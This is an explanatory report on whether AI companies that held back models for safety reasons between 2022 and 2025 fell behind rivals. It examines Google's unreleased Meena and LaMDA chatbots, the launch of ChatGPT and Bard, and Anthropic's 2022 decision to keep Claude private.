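# Whether cautious AI developers fell behind: evidence from 2022 to 2025

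## What counts as caution and what counts as falling behind

Large language models learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write, and carry out tasks such as programming. A small group of companies builds the most capable ones, called frontier models. Between 2022 and 2025, several of these companies withheld a model, delayed its release or restricted its use, citing safety, while competitors released theirs. How much this caution set them back matters for policy because many people who want governments to slow AI development argue that a company slowing down alone would fall too far behind.

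The usual argument is that careful developers fall behind because they slow down while careless ones do not. An early version appears in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, an organization then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR was urging developers to adopt these policies, in which a developer states how capable a model it can handle safely with its present safeguards, and at what point it would stop training or releasing models until the safeguards improve. METR conceded that the policies could leave the world in more danger than before if cautious developers "end up slowing down in order to avoid risks" while others "move forward as fast as they can". It therefore proposed a clause that would let a developer continue past that point if it judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies, including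 intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

The worry is older than METR's text. OpenAI's founding Charter had already warned of a late race that left no time for safety precautions (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The worry also continued after 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that if one developer paused and the rest did not, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", but added that this situation "has not yet arisen". By July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country (reproduced in Mowshowitz,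 *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does better if all hold back, but whoever holds back alone loses.

That comparison fits only if a company that holds back alone loses, which is an empirical question. It may not lose, for several reasons. Caution may take no extra time if the company builds its safeguards while training the model. Rivals may be no closer to a release. The company may regain a lost lead within months. Customers may even pay for caution. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credited Anthropic's safety reputation with helping the company win large business customers at a time when investors valued it at $183 billion.

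### The companies and the dates

Fortune (2026) counts four big AI companies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude and has tied its public identity to safety more closely than the others. Google, with its laboratory DeepMind, makes Gemini, and Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek also matter because they have published the weights of their models (the learned numbers that make a model work) for anyone to download.

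Most of the release dates below from 2023 onward come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The policy date comes from Anthropic's list of versions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Google announces LaMDA, a conversational model, without opening it to the public |
| 2022 | Anthropic has an early version of Claude and keeps it private |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
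| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; Anthropic releases Claude |
| September 2023 | Anthropic adopts the first Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | Google releases Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| February 2024 | Anthropic releases Claude 3 Opus, which edges past GPT-4 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights |
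| March 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro becomes the most capable model |
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 and activates a stricter set of safeguards, ASL-3 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| November 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro takes the lead |
| December 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro takes it back |

### Forms of caution

In this report, a developer is cautious when it chooses, for a stated safety reason, to release later, release less, add safeguards or turn business away. These choices have different drawbacks.

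The most drastic form of caution is to withhold a working model from the public with no release date. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts AI systems into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and places Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher at the closed end. A company that withholds a model earns no direct revenue from it and can't learn from how the public uses it.

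In a staged release, the developer gives a few users the model before the rest, or gives the public a weaker version before the full one, and studies the risks in between. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, which it released in four sizes over nine months. A leak can cut the process short. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on hosted servers in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days later, as Solaiman recounts. A more recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities on its own. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic's partners were already using it to find and fix bugs before any public release. It can be hard to tell withholding from delay until afterwards. Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 with no planned release date, and by March 2023 the decision looked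 like a delay of some months.

A developer can also release a model on time with safeguards around it. In October 2024 Anthropic described its plans for ASL-3 in four layers: controls on who gets access, classifiers (smaller models that screen questions and answers), slower monitoring for patterns of misuse, and rapid repairs when somebody gets past the other three. Such layers take computing power and engineers' time, can slow the answers down, and sometimes block harmless requests. They need not delay a release, although building them can if the company starts late.

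A developer that refuses business keeps its model on sale but closes it to certain customers or uses. The best-known case is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company listed the Pentagon among the risks to investors in its share prospectus. The loss from refusing business is at least partly visible in the contracts that go to other suppliers.

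Restraint for financial reasons does not count as caution under this definition. Anthropic has committed less money to data centers than the largest technology companies, but Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed this to the risk that a slight miscalculation could ruin the company financially. Having less computing power may well slow a developer down, but it would be a mistake to attribute that slowdown to safety.

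A single decision is also easier to classify as cautious than a whole company is. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse, but its release of ChatGPT three years later started the AI race.

### Ahead in what?

Capability leads and market leads are separate. A company has a capability lead when it has the best model, measured here mainly by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Epoch AI builds from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). It has a market lead when it has the most users or the most revenue.

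In 2024 Anthropic twice had the most capable model, but it remained far behind OpenAI in revenue. By Epoch AI's estimate, Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on February 29 by about a third of a point, well within the measurement error, and an updated GPT-4 passed it 40 days later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then led more clearly, for 84 days from June. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Epoch AI analysts You and Bye (2026) put the two companies' combined annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025. Anthropic's share was about $1 billion, or roughly 15%.

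A company can fall behind in one part of the AI market without falling behind in others. Amodei has said that holding Claude back in 2022 probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, but that claim doesn't cover its effect on sales to businesses, where the company later grew fastest. By August 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion, against more than $40 billion for OpenAI, but the two companies count revenue differently. When a customer buys access through a cloud provider, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its own share. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) warns against a direct comparison for this reason. Anthropic may still be ahead on a common standard, but by less than these figures suggest.

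### Four questions for each case

Companies sometimes announce research systems that are too slow, too expensive to run or too often wrong to make good products. If LaMDA or the early Claude was such a system, its developer lost little by holding it back for safety, since there was not yet much to sell. Outsiders can seldom check whether a model was ready. Solaiman points out that the developer of a closed system can choose which results to show, for instance only pictures of animals or of people in silhouette, and that such a selection reveals little about what the system can do in general.

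A decision that improves safety can also serve other purposes. Keeping code and training methods secret makes both misuse and copying harder, and Solaiman lists both as motives for secrecy. In her survey of releases from 2018 to 2022, language models with fewer than six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Either fear of misuse or the wish to protect an expensive asset would produce this pattern. A stated safety reason is enough for a decision to count as caution, but if the company would have waited anyway, its concern for safety did not slow it down.

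Whether a rival gained during a delay depends on the date as much as on the length of the delay. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for 352 days. The models that have led since then, up to June 2026, held the position for a median of about seven weeks, so a developer that held back a leading model for two months in 2025 could easily have missed its whole time in the lead. A rival's gain in customers may last longer than a lead on the index, or may start with a weaker model that was released first.

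The hardest question is what would probably have happened if Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022. In an account NDTV reported in February 2026, Amodei guessed that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI" by waiting, and that the world probably gained a few months before the race began. Both guesses are plausible, but neither can be checked. OpenAI's revenue for all of 2022, including the first month of ChatGPT, was reportedly $28 million, so nobody could have judged the size of the market from sales. Claude might have had ChatGPT's success. Or it might have drawn a few thousand enthusiasts and prompted OpenAI and Google to hurry, which Amodei says the company feared.

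### Why the record is hard to read

From March 2023 to the end of 2025, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the top model on Epoch AI's index. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts twelve companies that have adopted safety frameworks of the kind METR proposed, but most have never been near the front, so they had no lead to lose, whether or not they were cautious. With only three companies and a handful of decisions to compare, one unusual success can reverse the apparent lesson.

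There is even less evidence for the international version of the argument. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause in September 2026 because China would not pause. According to Epoch AI, American companies have developed every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps of four to 14 months. Those figures suggest how long the American lead might last during a halt if Chinese progress continued unchanged, but they cannot show what would happen in one, since no such halt took place.

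Much of the evidence on motives comes from the companies themselves, often years later. Amodei described the 2022 decision more than three years afterward, in an account that makes Anthropic look both early and responsible. That is no reason to think it false, and he said the decision was well documented at the time, but a statement from 2022 would be stronger evidence than a recollection from 2026. What a company says about its motives may also depend on its audience. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company's prospectus plays down to investors how much Anthropic would really give up for safety. A company addressing regulators or recruits has reason to play it up.

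Epoch AI's index has no scores for models from before 2023, so it cannot show whether LaMDA or the unreleased Claude was ahead of OpenAI's models at the time.

The companies also started with different amounts of money, computing power and talent, which can make the same delay harmless for one developer and ruinous for another. Google could leave a chatbot unreleased and still pay for the next one out of its advertising business. Amodei has said that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines it would "lose and stop existing as a company", which is a reasonable fear for a startup with one product. These differences can also hide a delay's effects. You and Bye suggest, as one explanation, that AI revenue jumped in 2026 because coding agents, programs that write software with little supervision, became good enough around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If they are right, Anthropic's rise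 is weak evidence about how much its caution in 2022 hurt it, because a product that did not exist in 2022 made up for whatever it lost.

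## Google's unreleased chatbots and the launch of ChatGPT

Google had a working chatbot almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, started it as a side project around 2018. Google did not disclose it outside the company until January 2020, when De Freitas and other Google researchers published a paper on the chatbot, which they called Meena.

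*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation to predict what a person would say next. Paid online crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. The researchers included specificity because vague replies can easily seem sensible. A trivial bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and everything else with "ok" made sense 70% of the time. Meena averaged 79% across the two criteria, against 86% for people, and scored 23 points higher than the existing chatbots in the comparison. Versions of Meena that predicted text better also scored higher with the crowd workers, so the researchers thought a human-level score might be within reach. The score did not measure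 whether replies were offensive or dangerous.

### The refused requests

The fullest account of what happened next is *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business. It relies heavily on unnamed current and former employees. Meena's team wanted to release the chatbot, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Meena until 2020, told the newspaper that Google's leadership refused because the chatbot did not meet its AI principles on safety and fairness. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had announced those principles in 2018. A Google spokesman was vaguer, saying that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years.

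Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, then joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Shazeer and De Freitas kept asking Google to release it. They wanted to give outside researchers access and to add LaMDA to Google Assistant, a voice helper with more than 500 million monthly users. Later they also asked for a public demo. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not allow the demo. Pichai presented LaMDA at Google's annual conference in May 2021, but the audience could not try it. He played two prerecorded conversations, in which LaMDA answered questions as if it were Pluto and a paper airplane.

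De Freitas and Shazeer left Google in late 2021. Pichai had asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but had not promised to release it. They incorporated a startup, Character Technologies, that November and opened its role-playing chatbots to the public in 2022.

Google may have come close to a release in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who tested LaMDA and became convinced it was sentient, told the Journal that Google considered launching a version at that year's conference but dropped the plan when his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. Google fired him later that year and has said his concerns had no merit. No other named witness confirms his account, which gives him a large part in the decision. According to the trade site PPC Land, Google did announce a public-facing version of LaMDA at the conference, an app called AI Test Kitchen that confined the model to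 a few narrow exercises.

### What LaMDA could do

By then Google had published the details in *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), which described a model with up to 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. The researchers had trained it for 58 days on 1,024 of Google's own chips, using 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and web text. The extra size made its conversation better but did little for its safety, so they turned to human ratings.

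Google's researchers had crowd workers hold 8,000 conversations with LaMDA. Some workers chatted naturally, some raised sensitive topics, and some tried to provoke the model into breaking its safety objectives, which ruled out things such as harmful suggestions and unfair bias. Three other workers then checked each reply, which counted as safe if, for each objective, at least two of them found no violation. The researchers used these labels to train LaMDA to predict how raters would judge replies, including its own.

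In use, LaMDA wrote several candidate replies to each message and discarded those whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It ranked the rest by the score

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

where each P is LaMDA's own estimate of the probability that raters would agree with the label, and sent the reply with the highest score. The researchers also ran the same predictors over 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue, kept 800,000 that passed, and trained LaMDA further on those.

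To stop LaMDA from making things up, Google's researchers trained it to use a search system, a calculator and a translator before answering. In one example, LaMDA's first draft said that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, although Miró had already been working for half a century when she had her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, LaMDA replaced this claim with a sourced one, that Gascoigne had practiced Japanese flower arrangement.

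With these measures in place, known sources supported 73.2% of the replies in which LaMDA made claims about the outside world. When it played Mount Everest to teach people about the mountain, about 30% of its replies contained facts that crowd workers could not trace to a source. Unsupported statements are not always false, but these are poor figures for a company that sells its ability to answer questions. LaMDA also remained well below the crowd workers' own level on safety, and the people who tried to provoke bad replies mostly found common problems and missed rare ones. Thoppilan and colleagues called their work a recipe from which Google could eventually build production-ready versions.

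### ChatGPT, the code red and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it passed a million users within days. At a Google staff meeting the following week, one of the most popular questions from employees was whether the company had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA for so long. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the longtime head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had similar capabilities but more to lose, because people have to be able to trust Google's answers. According to a CNBC report that Newsio (2022) reproduced, Dean spoke of "reputational risk" and said that Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". He joked that when such models are unsure, they'll just tell you that elephants lay the largest eggs. He said the technology was not yet good enough for a broad rollout. Gizmodo inferred that Google did not plan to rush its models out.

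Google changed its plan within weeks. By the end of December, its executives had declared a "code red", a company-wide emergency, moved several teams to AI work, and called in the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to discuss the response. Many press reports said Pichai had issued the alert, but he later denied it, according to a history of Google's AI products on doc.surf. Alba and Nylen (2023) report in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* that the US Justice Department, which was suing Google over its search monopoly, described the code red as an order to put generative AI into all of the company's major products.

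In January 2023, Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI. On February 6, one day before Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. Fortune (2023) reported that Bard ran on LaMDA. At first, only selected testers could use Bard.

Google's promotional material showed Bard claiming that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A ground-based telescope had done so in 2004. On February 8, after the press noticed the mistake, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, closed almost 8% lower, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. Google employees called the announcement "rushed", "botched" and "un-Googley" on an internal forum, according to Slashdot's *Google Employees Criticize CEO For 'Rushed, Botched' Announcement of GPT Competitor Bard*, which cites a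 CNBC story.

The shares probably fell less because of one wrong answer about a telescope than because Google looked unprepared in its main business, since Microsoft's preview of its chatbot also contained factual errors. Google seemed unsure what Bard was for. *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting* (Elias, 2023) reports that in early March, executives who had presented Bard largely as a search service told staff that it was not just about search, but gave no specific uses. Google opened Bard to the public later that month, nearly four months after ChatGPT.

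### Was LaMDA as good as ChatGPT?

Several people familiar with LaMDA have said that it was comparable to ChatGPT or better. In TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, Lemoine predicted in December 2022 that LaMDA "would smoke ChatGPT" if Google released it. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later worked at Google, called it "ChatGPT before ChatGPT" in an interview described in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, thought it was as good as ChatGPT and perhaps better. None of them offered a side-by-side test.

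Pichai's account has shifted. At the staff meeting in December 2022, he and Dean claimed that Google had capabilities similar to ChatGPT's. In a podcast interview in April 2026, he still said that Google had "even conceived the product" that became ChatGPT, but added that the internal version he saw was "a lot more toxic", according to PPC Land. He also said that LaMDA had not had enough reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026).

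In RLHF, people compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The developer then adjusts the original model over many rounds of trial and error so that it produces answers with high predicted ratings. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way. The LaMDA paper supports Pichai's claim, at least for the version that existed at the start of 2022. Google's researchers had collected human ratings and trained LaMDA to predict them, but they did not take the last step, reinforcement learning. They used the predictions only to choose among finished replies and to select dialogue for the model to imitate. RLHF changes what a model writes, whereas a filter can only pick the best of the replies already written, so if all of them are evasive or wrong, the user still gets an evasive or wrong reply.

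Pichai's two statements are compatible if the first was about the underlying model and the second about the finished product. Each was also convenient when he made it, since in 2022 he needed to reassure worried employees and in 2026 he was explaining why Google had not released its chatbot first. The lack of RLHF doesn't fully explain the delay. OpenAI had described the method publicly in early 2022, and Google already had the raters, the computing power and a working model for predicting ratings. If Google's leaders had wanted to launch a chatbot that year, they could have ordered the extra training.

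Bard's poor start does not settle how good LaMDA was, because Google built Bard on a lightweight version of the model. In late 2022, LaMDA was probably close to ChatGPT in fluency but less useful and less predictable, and some months of work would probably have closed most of the gap. ChatGPT was not very reliable either. In December 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned users that it was a mistake to rely on it "for anything important right now". Unlike OpenAI, Google was unwilling to release a chatbot with such a warning.

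### Why Google waited

Former and current insiders have given different reasons, and most of them had something to gain from the version they told.

| Reason for waiting | Who gave it, and when | The witness's interest |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or false answers | Jeff Dean, December 2022; Prabhakar Raghavan, head of search, October 2023; Sundar Pichai, April 2026 | All three spoke for Google, Raghavan under oath in its antitrust trial |
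| Bad publicity, especially after Microsoft's Tay | Gaurav Nemade, December 2022 and October 2023 | He had managed the product and gains if people think it was ahead of its time |
| Protection of search revenue | Mustafa Suleyman, May 2023 | He was running a rival chatbot company |
| The difficulty of launching anything at a large company | Noam Shazeer, January 2023 | He was promoting his startup |
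| Doubt about demand | No direct witness, but a remark by Dean in December 2022 points to it | Dean was answering employees who thought Google had missed its chance |
| The cost of running a chatbot | No named insider | – |

Raghavan testified that Google had thought it "not quite yet responsible" to put the technology in front of users because of concerns about "factuality and toxicity". This testimony was useful to Google because concern for the public was the obvious defense against the Justice Department's argument that the company had been well ahead in generative AI and had held it back for fear of losing its search monopoly. But the government also had a reason to prefer its theory, since it needed to show harm to consumers to win, and delayed innovation was one way to do that. A similar argument had helped it break up the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s. Alba and Nylen also point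 out that Google's executives played down its AI in court while the company was praising it to investors.

Better evidence comes from before the trial and before ChatGPT. Thoppilan and colleagues measured LaMDA's unsupported claims and unsafe replies in January 2022, when Google had no need for an excuse. Nemade, who had left the company, confirmed that leadership cited safety and fairness in refusing to release Meena. The concern and the faults were both real, but it is less clear that they were the reason Google did nothing for so long.

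Nemade mostly talks about publicity. He told TheWrap in December 2022 that Google thinks hard about anything that could damage its reputation, and he told Kantrowitz ten months later that public relations was always on its leaders' minds. Dean, who was still at Google, called the same worry "reputational risk." Google's leaders also remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Adolf Hitler. Google had been embarrassed too. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on its AI ethics team, said that Google had fired her over a paper on the dangers of models like LaMDA, which Google denied. Lemoine's claims about sentience followed in 2022.

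Suleyman rejected the safety explanation. In May 2023 he told the Washington Post that Google's leaders had not been cautious but "weren't willing to undermine their existing revenue streams and business models" (*Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*). Chatbots were a plausible threat to that revenue. Google earns money when people click on the ads beside its search results, and a chatbot that answers the question leaves them less to click on. Search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022, and the Journal's sources say that executives worried about the threat.

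Suleyman's later account is more mixed. After Microsoft hired him in 2024 to run its AI business, he recalled that about half of the people at Google had been "brutal skeptics" about LaMDA. They thought it would never be safe, would always make things up, and would undermine search. He was describing caution, even if he thought it misguided. He had also left Google to co-found a startup, Inflection AI, some months before ChatGPT appeared, so he knows less about the months just before the launch.

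Google refused requests to give a few outside researchers access to LaMDA, and fear of embarrassment fits those refusals best. A single screenshot of a racist reply could have put Google in the news, whoever had typed the question. Fear of losing search revenue cannot be the whole explanation, because this access would not have reduced advertising income. Fear of harming users cannot be either, because a small trial would have put very few people at risk and helped to find the faults.

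There is weaker evidence that Google did not know how much people would want a chatbot. Dean told employees that ChatGPT "really strikes a need that people seem to have", which sounds as if he had just learned it. Nemade's team had thought of uses for the technology such as video-game characters with complex personalities and a bot that would phone you to get you out of an awkward situation. The novelist Robin Sloan tried one of Google's AI experiments and soon found it of little use to him, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023). But De Freitas and Shazeer had been telling colleagues for years that chatbots would transform search, so Google's leaders had heard that there would be demand, even if they did not believe it.

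Cost is the least supported explanation for why Google held LaMDA back. The website Neuron Makers argues that a written answer cost Google far more to produce than a page of links. This is credible because LaMDA wrote several replies for each one it sent and could run several searches as it did so. Google also chose a lightweight version of LaMDA for Bard, which suggests that cost mattered once it had a large public to serve. But Google earned tens of billions of dollars a year in profit and could easily have paid for a demo with a few thousand users. Cost might explain why Google kept LaMDA out of its search engine, but not why outsiders could not try it at all.

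In a video interview posted in January 2023, Shazeer said the chatbot had "caused a bit of a stir" inside Google, but he didn't say what the stir was about. He said he and De Freitas decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

### Separating safety from business

Google's clearest early loss was De Freitas and Shazeer. They left a year before ChatGPT launched, after telling colleagues they were frustrated that Google would not let the public use their chatbot. Google had cited safety and fairness as its reasons at least once, so caution about safety was probably a good part of why they left. Google rehired Shazeer in 2024.

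Google also lost first place with the public. For most people ChatGPT was the first chatbot worth using, and for nearly four months Google had no public alternative. This did not immediately hurt its search business. Industry estimates in December 2022 still gave Google at least 90% of the market, and Morgan Stanley analysts said they remained confident in its position. Google later caught up with ChatGPT. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put Bard's successor, Gemini, at 900 million users by May 2026, level with ChatGPT.

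How much of that lost time was due to safety depends on what Google would have done with other priorities. If it had kept its safety standards but had no search business to protect, LaMDA would still have been toxic at times and often wrong, but Google would have had a strong reason to spend 2021 and 2022 fixing it and might well have opened a limited version by mid-2022. If it had instead cared about search revenue but not about safety or its reputation, it could have released LaMDA as a separate chatbot in 2021 and kept it away from the search page. On this reading, concerns about safety and reputation kept LaMDA from the public at first, while the search business made Google slow to fix its faults. The claim about the search business is a guess, because no outsider knows how many people Google had working on those faults or what a larger team could have achieved.

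Google's actions after ChatGPT fit this reading but don't prove it. The Justice Department argued that Google could not have moved so fast unless it had been holding back. The speed shows that the technology was close to ready, but not why Google had waited. A company sincerely concerned about safety could also change its mind once a rival had gone first, because a second flawed chatbot adds less harm than the first, and people had by then begun to learn not to trust chatbots, as TheWrap had predicted. Still, when Google explained the timing of Bard, it said that there was so much excitement about the technology that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. It did not cite any breakthrough in safety. Its standard for release had dropped because it now had more to lose by waiting. Nemade is convinced that Google would have kept withholding the technology if not for OpenAI.

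Google made its mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope while hurrying to announce Bard before Microsoft's event, so the $100 billion fall in Alphabet's value resulted from haste. Google's earlier caution contributed only by leaving it so little time. A staged release of LaMDA in 2021 or 2022 would have caused some embarrassment, but it would also have given Google a year or more of experience with real users before it had to compete.

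Google's motives for caution in search itself can't be separated, because search is where both false answers and a fall in ad clicks would have done the most damage. In October 2023, seven months after Bard opened, Google still offered AI-written answers on its search page only to people in the United States, India and Japan who had opted in, and it attached a warning about the answers' limits. The worry about accuracy, at least, was justified. When Google showed AI answers to ordinary search users in 2024, some of the answers advised people to eat rocks and to put glue on pizza.

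## Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022

In 2022, Anthropic was a startup of about 50 people, founded the year before. It had no search business to protect and little reputation to lose, so it lacked most of the commercial motives that make Google's caution hard to interpret. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, describes employees in awe of the chatbot they had just finished training, which they named Claude. Amodei knew that releasing it could make the company rich and famous, but he kept it private. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT.

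### What existed in 2022

Accounts differ slightly on when the first Claude was trained. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) dates the training to the spring of 2022, while Perrigo writes that Anthropic finished it in the summer. Both may be right, since developers usually train a model to predict text first and then train it to act as a chatbot.

The first Claude was a bot inside Slack, an office messaging program, according to an automated Summify summary of Y Combinator's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), an August interview with co-founder Tom Brown. Few people can have used it, presumably only Anthropic's own staff and anyone they chose to show it to.

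Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, but the release seems to have made little impression on the public. In a July New York Times article, *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, Roose (2023) still introduced Claude as a new chatbot a few weeks from its release.

Anthropic's explanation for the wait has shifted in emphasis. In the March 2023 essay, the company said it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities and had used Claude for safety research "rather than public deployments". By Perrigo's account, Amodei wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Amodei gave much the same reason in 2026 and called the situation a "one-time overhang", meaning that a few companies could see how powerful the models had become but the public could not. According to the automated summary of Brown's interview,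 Anthropic was unsure how Claude would affect society and also lacked the infrastructure to serve it to many users. An automated summary is weak evidence, but a startup of that size probably didn't have such infrastructure.

At first, it was not clear that Anthropic would sell anything. Shortly before he left OpenAI in late 2020, Amodei wrote a memo that contrasted "market" companies, which try to do good by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which study and address the dangers of AI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. Brown recalled that the founders "didn't know if we were necessarily going to make a product". Keeping Claude for research was therefore close to the original plan, which makes the stated motive more believable but also means that Amodei was not holding back a finished product.

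### What the delay cost

Amodei called the 2022 decision "very commercially expensive" in a February 2026 podcast interview, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed. The host, Nikhil Kamath, had told him that people distrust anyone who claims to be doing good, and that he might do better to admit he was after profit. Amodei answered that people should judge Anthropic by its actions, and gave the decision as his first example. He had a reason to put the cost high, because a higher cost made the example more persuasive. Perrigo had already written that the decision "likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars", without giving a calculation.

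ChatGPT drew far more users than OpenAI's staff had expected. Some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2023) quotes. It reached a million users in five days. Microsoft's $10 billion investment followed in January. Anthropic might have won some of those users and some of that investment by launching first, but probably not most of either.

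Claude does not seem to have been ready for release. By Amodei's account, Anthropic felt free to release it once another company had started the race. OpenAI did so with ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, but Claude came out more than three months later. Fear of starting a race cannot explain that delay. Anthropic may have spent the time on further safety tests, on the missing infrastructure, or on both. If it had decided to launch at the end of August and had needed as long to prepare, Claude would have appeared in December, at about the same time as ChatGPT. A company determined to be first could no doubt have moved faster by running fewer tests and accepting a less reliable service.

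OpenAI could also have responded quickly. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after Altman told employees to fast-track a chatbot. OpenAI's chatbot work would have been less advanced in September 2022, but Claude would still probably have had the market to itself for only weeks, compared with nearly four months for ChatGPT. OpenAI was also better prepared than Anthropic for a rush of users, because it already sold access to its models and had a $1 billion deal with Microsoft.

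The effect on Anthropic's funding is harder to judge. Perrigo reports that FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency firm, had invested $500 million in the company. FTX collapsed in November 2022, so Anthropic lost a rich backer just before OpenAI became famous. Microsoft had already committed to OpenAI, but Google or Amazon might have invested in Anthropic sooner or on better terms if it had had a hit product. Amazon put in billions of dollars in September 2023, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), and by mid-2024 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion in total. The wait may have delayed large-scale funding by some months at a time when leading models were getting much more expensive to train.

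Anthropic's most lasting loss is probably name recognition. In 2025 Claude was still less well known than ChatGPT, although businesses used it more by some metrics, as Fortune reported. That matters less to Anthropic than it would to many companies. Amodei told Kamath that Anthropic was "an enterprise company" whose job was to serve other companies, and that it disliked the idea of running ads, the usual way to earn money from people who don't pay. But if Anthropic had won over the public in 2022, it might have become a different kind of company.

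Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, according to the full Reuters story carried by Inside Retail. The 2022 decision does not explain all of that. Around late 2024, for example, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them.

Perrigo also writes that many people in AI safety saw the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money, and so found Amodei more credible than other executives who gave similar warnings. In October 2023 researchers at Georgetown University's CSET, a technology policy center, used the delay as an example of a costly signal, a statement or action that will hurt the sender if it doesn't follow through. One of them, Helen Toner, sat on OpenAI's board, and their unfavorable comparison of ChatGPT's release with Anthropic's delay reportedly angered Altman.

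CSET's researchers distinguished several kinds of cost and classed Claude's delay as an installment cost, which the sender incurs in the future and cannot offset. The delay seems to fit better under another of their categories, reducible costs, which the sender incurs up front and can offset over time. Anthropic gave up its chance to launch first in 2022, and its reputation for safety later helped it win business customers.

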